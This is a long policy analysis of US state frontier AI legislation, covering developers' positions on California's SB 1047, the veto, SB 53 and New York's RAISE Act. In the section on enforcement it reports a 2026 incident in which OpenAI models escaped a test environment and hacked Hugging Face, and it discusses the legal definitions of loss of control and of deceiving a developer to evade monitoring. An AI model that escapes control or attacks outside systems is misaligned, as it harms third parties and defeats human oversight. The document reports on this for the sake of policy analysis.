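OpenAI objected that the federal government, rather than a state, should set rules for frontier models. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing these models safely and the intent behind some of the provisions. But Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the rules should be federal because they affected national security and American competitiveness. He thought federal agencies had more expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also cited a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decide not to release models in the state.

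OpenAI did not criticize the compute threshold or the cost test. It praised Biden's executive order, which used the same 10^26 threshold. It mentioned the safety protocols only to argue that a state should not oversee them. Wiener pointed out that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision, and he dismissed the concern about companies leaving California, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024).

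Moving a headquarters out of the state would have achieved little, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as Lovely notes. A developer could have avoided the bill by withholding its models from California, but it would have lost a very large market. Wiener reminded start-up founders that people had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law and that it never happened, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

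OpenAI's case for federal regulation was stronger in principle than in practice. One national law would be simpler to follow than many state laws, and federal agencies know more about weapons. Wiener told Lovely that "one strong federal law" would be preferable, but he did not expect Congress to pass one. OpenAI's letter supported three federal bills that, by its description, would have given congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of those measures would have required developers to have a safety plan. The Republican Party had also promised to repeal the executive order, and President Trump did so five months after OpenAI sent its letter.

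Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about state action. Anthropic (2024) agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but it thought dangerous misuse could become possible in one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that California draw on federal guidance when writing its own rules.

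A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would also prefer a national law. The Markup reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta sent lawmakers lengthy letters, and that all three companies said little about whistleblower protections. Microsoft had proposed licenses for highly capable models the year before, so its neutrality on a bill without licenses was a notable retreat.

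Google was more hostile, claiming in a letter quoted by The Markup that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) summarizes Google DeepMind's objections as the burden on developers, the damage to innovation and the risk of fragmented regulation. Google had opposed compute thresholds in Brussels in 2023, but neither account mentions it making that argument against SB 1047.

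### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's letter of July 23 is the most detailed statement of what a developer wanted from the bill. Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the current text but would support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", under which developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, and would have a reason to make it effective.

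Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to enforce them. It cited its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which senior staff had spent months drafting but still found ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product. If a company had this much trouble interpreting its own rules, Anthropic argued, a new state agency could easily make mistakes.

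Anthropic wanted the law to rely on deterrence. Companies would choose the content of their protocols, and the state would act before a catastrophe only if they failed to publish or implement one, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

Anthropic's letter compared AI models with ordinary products under existing law. A court would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse. That is a substantial concession from a developer, and Anthropic's proposal would have kept liability for the worst outcomes.

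The threat of liability would be too weak a deterrent for the catastrophes the bill addressed, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Anthropic wrote that skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But most of the people harmed in a mass-casualty event would be members of the public with no say in that choice. Wiener told Lovely that the bill's supporters liked most of Anthropic's proposals but were reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs.

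Legislators accepted part of the list:

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly accepted: penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
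| Delete rules requiring uniform prices for computing and model access | Accepted |
| Delete the duty of cloud companies to identify customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Rejected: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly accepted: a $10 million test in addition to the compute threshold |
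| Let an agency raise the threshold for covered models | Accepted in a broader form: the agency could also lower the compute figure |

The last request shows that Anthropic accepted 10^26 operations and $100 million as the starting point. It called a safety framework a reasonable burden for any company able to train such a model. But it asked only for a power to raise the threshold, which would reduce the number of covered models. Better algorithms are a reason to allow lowering it too. The final bill was better on this point, although the cost test would have limited the effect of any reduction.

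In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He thought the main benefits were that the bill would require every covered developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, give courts a clearer standard of care, and give companies a reason to invest in research on reducing risk.

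Amodei also defended the definition of a covered model. He wrote that it clearly focused on models that took substantial resources to develop, so it would affect Anthropic and other large laboratories while "largely exempting smaller players". Andreessen Horowitz had claimed the opposite.

The letter's remaining concerns were about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, and auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including vague terms such as "reasonable care". Amodei worried that this might bring back prescriptive rules indirectly, and that the attorney general's power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach. Anthropic still disliked the 72-hour deadline, the duties on cloud companies and the breadth of the whistleblower protections, but thought these were manageable if officials used good judgment.

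People disagree about whether Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom amounted to support. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, describes Anthropic as eventually coming out in support. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) calls the company neutral on the final version, and argues that someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing might still prefer to wait for a better one. "Neutral" seems the more accurate description of what Anthropic asked for, because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. But the letter was more favorable than neutral, since Amodei wrote that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

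### Meta and the problem of open models

Meta objected to the bill's duties and their effect on models with publicly available weights. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no established benchmarks for the safety tests it required. He also called its obligations on open-source providers unrealistic and said it would discourage one way small companies compete.

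The lack of agreed tests was a difficulty in 2024, as Anthropic also acknowledged. Anthropic thought each developer should write its own tests and improve them with experience, while Meta saw the lack of standards as a reason not to impose the duty. Sherman's objection would apply equally to a capability threshold, since officials can't use test results to decide which models a law covers without accepted tests.

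Meta's objection about open models was stronger. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise what others do with them, but the bill would still have required it to take reasonable care that neither the model nor covered derivatives caused critical harm. According to The Markup, Meta argued that developers would publish less for fear of being held responsible for other people's uses. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many start-ups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. The bill could therefore have harmed start-ups that did not have to comply with it.

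Wiener replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements were true or nearly true of the amended text, but they did not fully answer the concern about liability. Supporters went further in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, saying that a developer could publish a covered model if it had tested the model and reasonably concluded that it was safe enough. Wiener also amended the bill to require that developers be able to shut down only the models they controlled, which addressed the fear that every downloaded copy would need an off switch.

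The bill's effect on Meta would have depended on test results. If tests showed that a model could not give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, Meta could have published it with little legal risk. If a model could give such help, the bill might well have prevented its release, because users can remove safeguards from published weights. That would have seriously restricted Meta's business, but in the case where a restriction was easiest to justify. At the time, none of Meta's published models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to cross that threshold.

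Trade associations made broader claims. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying it demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". By then the text required reasonable care, not guarantees, and a court would have considered how careful the developer had been. The associations' other complaints, about shutdown powers and the duty to identify cloud customers, referred to provisions actually in the bill.

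Membership in these associations was a poor guide to a company's own view. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, but Anthropic's letters were far more favorable to it than TechNet was.

### Support from Elon Musk and laboratory employees

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill. *SB 1047 our side of the story* lists xAI itself as a supporter, but no known letter from xAI sets out the company's view of the threshold or the duties. The endorsement still matters because xAI was training frontier models and would have had to comply.

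Some employees disagreed publicly with their companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on September 9 that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill. They believed that "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks". Some people with inside knowledge therefore considered the risks serious enough to justify a law their employers opposed or only partly accepted. The signatories were a small share of the four companies' staff, and some had already left, so the statement does not show what most employees thought.

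One anonymous researcher at a leading company also told Lovely that colleagues working on safety seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and annoyed by Anthropic's July letter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, was the best-known supporter from inside the industry. He predicted that the damage to AI progress would "fail to materialize" and told the news organization CalMatters that companies should not be trusted to follow their own procedures when money and power were at stake. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to raise concerns.

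Kokotajlo cited a 2022 case in which Microsoft allegedly released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's internal rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful. The Assembly committee estimated in 2024 that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold, so OpenAI had no covered model in 2022, and the bill's main duties and whistleblower protections would not have applied to it. The example does suggest that companies can ignore their own rules.

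Wiener had a similar reason for wanting a binding law. Companies had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models, but, he said, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years". A company may break its promise if its leadership changes or it runs short of money.

The positions divide as follows:

| Developer | Overall position | Threshold | Duties | Liability and enforcement | State or federal |
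|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No objection | No specific objection | Opposed enforcement by state agencies | Wanted federal regulation only |
| Anthropic, July | Support if amended | Accepted, with a power to raise it | Wanted companies to choose the content of their protocols | Wanted liability mainly after harm | Accepted a state law |
| Anthropic, August | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Defended it | Some remaining concerns | Concerned about injunctions and audits | Preferred federal in theory, but accepted state action |
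| Google | Opposed unless amended | None known | Too burdensome | None known | Warned of fragmentation |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" | None known | No standards for the required tests | Feared responsibility for other people's use of open models | None known |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral | None known | None known | None known | Preferred a national law |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it | None known | None known | None known | None known |

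### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he described the key question as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

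Newsom's argument that the bill missed some dangerous models resembles Google's argument against the EU's threshold, and it has the same limits. If small models are dangerous, the natural response is to cover some of them too, perhaps with a capability test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that Newsom meant the argument seriously, because he would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. That prediction seems right, since a wider bill would have attracted more opposition, but it does not refute Newsom's argument.

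The argument is strongest against the cost test. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold as evidence about smaller models emerged, but a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt because it fell below the $100 million cost test. Wiener had used that test to reassure people who feared for start-ups. No change to the figure could have satisfied both them and critics worried about small models, because lowering it would have covered more small developers and raising it would have exempted more small models.

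Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" that a large system performed, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. Rules based on use make sense for hiring or medical software, but they fit badly with the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a person seeking help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot outside any high-risk setting. The bill's safety protocol and tests also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to repeat them for each simple task.

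Newsom's call for better evidence was more persuasive. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Nobody had shown that serious danger began at 10^26 operations, and the Assembly committee had acknowledged that models of that size might be harmless. The bill partly addressed this by requiring the Government Operations Agency to update the compute figures every year in light of the scientific literature. But the first update was not due until January 2027, and Newsom did not mention the requirement in his veto message.

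OpenAI's central argument did not persuade Newsom. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and rejected the view that the state had no role in risks to national security. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, the bill's most important duty. But he criticized the bill's threshold, which OpenAI had not questioned and Anthropic had defended.

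Wiener called the veto a "setback" for oversight of large corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Legal Dive quotes Wiener warning that companies building a powerful technology would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was slightly too strong, because the executive order's reporting duty was still in force, but it was accurate about safety precautions.

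A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the objection to regulating by compute was evidently not absolute. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates." It had described SB 1047 less harshly in August 2024, when it told Newsom that the bill's safety protocols were flexible and that companies could decide the details.

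## California's SB 53, enacted in 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to accept EU or federal arrangements in place of state requirements, and trade associations objected to the bill's revenue test. None of them is known to have asked for a different compute threshold.

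### Duties at each level

SB 53 calls any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer", and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million a "large frontier developer". Companies must count the operations from all stages of training, which the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had left unclear. The law does not cover a company that only lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

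The text in AGORA divides the duties as follows:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly |
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
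| Risks from internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees who work on these risks | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

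The lower level is weak because its model report contains nothing about safety and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore ignore the reporting rules without risking a fine under the act, although its employees could still sue over retaliation.

The law doesn't require developers at either level to disclose training compute, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies it covers. For example, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^26 operations included none from Anthropic, but Anthropic told legislators that the bill would govern developers like itself. The state relies on companies to count their own compute and acknowledge that they are covered.

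### How legislators narrowed the bill

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a version of the bill that used compute alone to decide which developers were covered (*SB 53*, 2025). The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to exempt smaller start-ups, and independent audits to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols. Amendments on September 5 raised the revenue threshold and removed the audits, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

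| Provision | July 2025, with the committee's changes | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | All of a covered developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
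| Reportable loss of control | If it caused death, injury or property damage | If it caused death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who work on these risks |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |

A few changes, however, made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered that figure to 50. The July version would also have exempted every developer below the revenue threshold, while the enacted law applies the basic duties to them.

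If a developer trained one model above 10^26 operations, the July version would also have covered its other foundation models, although the developer could have explained why some posed no material risk. The enacted version covers only models that cross the threshold themselves. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then distills it into a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The July version would have required a safety report on both, but the enacted law requires one only on the larger model, even if most customers use the smaller one. The July version therefore largely avoided the distillation problem for models made by the same company.

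### The working group's advice on thresholds

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose their safety practices and outsiders check the claims. It cited a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 47 percent for transparency about risks and 31 percent for transparency about how they reduced those risks.

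The group thought no single threshold was adequate, because the possible measures have different practical strengths. It pointed to the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission consider evidence other than compute. The group also wanted a way to update the figures and replace the measures, whichever ones legislators chose.

It also cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of a company, such as its size, because a small company might build a dangerous model and a large company in another industry might fall under the law for experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, since a bank or retailer with billions in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations. The first problem remains, because a small developer has only the basic duties however dangerous its model is.

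The law provides for updates, but slowly. The Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations, the first by January 1, 2027, and the committee expected that these could include criteria based on capabilities as well as new figures. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt any change, whereas the Attorney General could have acted faster under the July version. If legislators acted on the first recommendation in September 2027 and the change took effect the following January, the largest training runs would have quadrupled in the year after the recommendation was due, at the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported.

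SB 53 also departed from the group's advice on verification. The group called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. The enacted law requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it sets no minimum for that use and omits the audit requirement in an earlier version of the bill.

### Anthropic's endorsement

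Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three days after the amendments. It called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but said there was always a risk that the threshold would miss some powerful models. It also wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to have the power to update the rules as technology changed, which the legislature had just taken away from the Attorney General.

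In July 2024, Anthropic asked for a power to raise SB 1047's threshold, which would have reduced the number of models covered. In 2025, it worried instead that SB 53's threshold might cover too few models.

Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Dario Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that SB 53 could go further, but that SB 1047's precise tests would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date. He also liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies, saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition."

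### OpenAI's request for another way to comply

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. The letter does not mention SB 53 or any threshold.

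Lehane reasonably argued for relying on federal testing because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise that a state does not have. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law often blamed for delaying construction. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) said that about 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures and that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

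The proposal was much too generous. A company would have qualified by signing a framework or agreement, whether or not it kept its promises. The European Commission could not impose fines under the AI Act until August 2026, so for the first seven months of SB 53 a signatory could have been exempt in California without risking EU fines. An agreement with CAISI would have been an even poorer substitute, because such agreements were voluntary and covered testing, not whistleblowers or published safety frameworks.

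The enacted law includes a narrower version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route violates SB 53 if it fails to follow the federal rules. The law has no such arrangement for the EU code or for the other duties.

OpenAI's objection had barely changed since 2024, when it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It did not challenge the compute threshold in either year. It also asked California to exempt smaller developers from burdensome rules, which a high threshold does automatically.

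Google and Meta were quieter about SB 53 than they had been about SB 1047. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's September 2025 list of supporters and opponents, which did not include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft or xAI.

### The trade associations' case against the revenue test

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, a TechNet member in 2024, again took a different position from TechNet.

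In a joint letter that the committee reproduces, the associations argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as a small company that had built an influential and potentially risky model, and quoted the working group's warning about company-level thresholds. They also said the bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had $500 million in revenue. This claim overlooked the basic duties the bill places on smaller frontier developers.

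The associations were right that revenue is a poor measure of danger, but DeepSeek is a bad example. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations included none from DeepSeek, so removing the revenue test would probably not have brought the company under the law. The law would have needed a lower compute threshold or a capability test to cover it. The associations asked for a risk-based framework covering all frontier models, but did not explain how it would identify models like DeepSeek's. Since their members included some of the largest developers, they also had an interest in subjecting smaller competitors to the same requirements.

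Their other complaints concerned the duties:

- They wanted the law to say that a developer was not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.
- They considered summaries of internal risks every three months unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal them.
- They asked for more flexible reporting deadlines and at least 60 days to correct violations.
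- They argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers.

The first request was reasonable. SB 53 counts the developer's own modifications but does not make clear who is responsible after another company changes the model. The objection about whistleblowers was weaker. As the working group pointed out, a company can create a risk and break its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. The associations also complained of a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, but that is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

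### The same threshold in a weaker law

SB 53 dropped most of what developers had disliked in SB 1047. It has no duty of reasonable care before releasing a model, no ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous ones, no shutdown requirement and no duty for cloud companies to identify customers. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, while SB 1047's could have exceeded $10 million for a first violation. For a company that just qualifies as large under SB 53, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue.

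SB 1047 and SB 53 both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, although SB 53 replaced the $100 million cost test with a revenue test. The compute threshold does not appear to have been the main obstacle, at least for Newsom, who accepted it when the duties attached to it were light. Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53, and Newsom signed SB 53 even though it also leaves out the small, specialized models he had worried about in his veto message. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

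A less flattering explanation for the companies' acceptance of SB 53 is that they preferred a weak law to a stronger one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was somewhat weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. KQED's article links to a Politico report that OpenAI and others apparently had input on the September amendments. Meanwhile, a New York bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation was awaiting the governor's decision.

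This explanation does not fit Anthropic well. SB 53 resembles the proposal the company made in July 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it includes the 15-day reporting deadline that legislators rejected at the time. But it leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had been willing to accept, so the law Anthropic endorsed was weaker in this respect than the one it had offered to support.

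The explanation fits OpenAI better. OpenAI did not support SB 53 in 2025, and its letter sought a way for companies like itself to satisfy state law through commitments they had already made. A company trying to limit its obligations would do this, but so would one that sincerely wanted a single set of rules. Neither motive depends on the compute threshold, so even a cynical reading of the companies' positions suggests that they cared mainly about the duties.

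### Compliance and enforcement since January 2026

The public can see only part of how companies have complied. They publish their safety frameworks and model reports, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymized report on incidents is not due until 2027.

The best-known alleged breach concerns OpenAI's Astra models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, OpenAI may have violated the law's requirements that large frontier developers follow their own frameworks and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model.

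The case also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A company with a detailed framework has more commitments it could violate than one with a vague framework. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The more detailed disclosure Anthropic requested would reduce this problem only if the law specified what the detail had to include.

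In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. The gap was in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, not its compute threshold, since Epoch AI already listed an OpenAI model above 10^26 operations. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if its behavior demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

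The bill's July 2025 version might well have covered the hack, because it included loss of control that damaged property. Legislators removed those words two months later to satisfy opponents.

OpenAI then asked California for a stronger law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company proposed in August that developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. It said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

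Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. His warning would be less persuasive if California imposed the requirements only on large frontier developers, because a start-up would then be exempt until it exceeded both the compute and revenue thresholds.

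In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, according to Nair in the trade publication Forkast. Among them, SB 813 would require independent risk assessments and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. A year earlier, legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53. OpenAI's change of position is some evidence against the theory that it wanted only the weakest possible law, but it came after an embarrassing incident that made new rules more likely anyway.

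*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), identifies three choices California still has to make in carrying out the law: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author, Cuéllar, led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic.

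Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek fines under SB 53, said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI. His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta blamed the Hugging Face hack on the lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

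Bonta also accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a general legal doctrine for conduct that harms or endangers the community. It has no compute threshold or revenue test, so Bonta could make the same claim against a developer whose models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. No court is known to have imposed a fine under SB 53 itself.

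## New York, Illinois and Massachusetts after SB 53

New York and Illinois followed California with frontier AI laws, and the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter proposal in July 2026. All three build on California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test, but they add different duties. New York requires faster incident reports, Illinois requires yearly audits, and the Massachusetts proposal would have outsiders evaluate the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI's stated objections were to the evaluations, not to the rule on who is covered.

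### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, six months before California enacted SB 53. The version the legislature passed that June resembled SB 1047. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing.

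Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. They promised to replace the cost test with a revenue test, lower the penalties and set up an oversight office, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that takes most of its definitions from SB 53, including the compute threshold, the revenue test and the two levels of developer.

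Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this as narrowing the group of companies with the heavier duties. That is true for start-ups. A laboratory that spent $150 million on a training run and earned $50 million that year would have had every duty under the original bill but now has only the basic ones. However, a company with $2 billion in revenue and a $70 million training run would have been exempt and now has every duty. Such companies will become more common as computing gets cheaper, so the revenue test should stay effective longer than the cost test it replaced.

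Dropping the distillation clause is harder to defend. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training a distilled model with 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, enough for the original bill to cover it. The amended act would not cover the same model, because its training compute is a tenth of the threshold, even if it can do most of what the model it was distilled from can do.

Anthropic's view of the act became more favorable between its passage and its signing. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, wrote on X that Anthropic had not taken a position, but that the fines could be a risk to smaller companies. The $100 million test made it unlikely that the act would cover such companies. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendments then cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When Hochul signed the bill, Anthropic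 and OpenAI both expressed support for it and called for a federal law.

### What New York added to California's duties

The amended act is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Anthropic had opposed the shorter deadline when it appeared in SB 1047.

New York also requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts for officials, and the company must renew it every two years. The filing requirement partly fixes a weakness in SB 53, under which a company can be covered without the state knowing. New York will have a list of companies that identify themselves as large frontier developers, though a company that miscounts its compute could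 still be missing from it. The large developers share the cost of the new office, which sits within the Department of Financial Services.

In other ways the act is only as strong as SB 53, or weaker. Only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to publish documents or report incidents, so, as in California, a smaller developer can ignore its basic duties with little consequence. The new text has no section on whistleblowers. It also repeats California's narrow definition of a loss of control, so New York's reporting rule probably would not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face either, even if the act had been in force. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

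### The campaigns for and against Alex Bores

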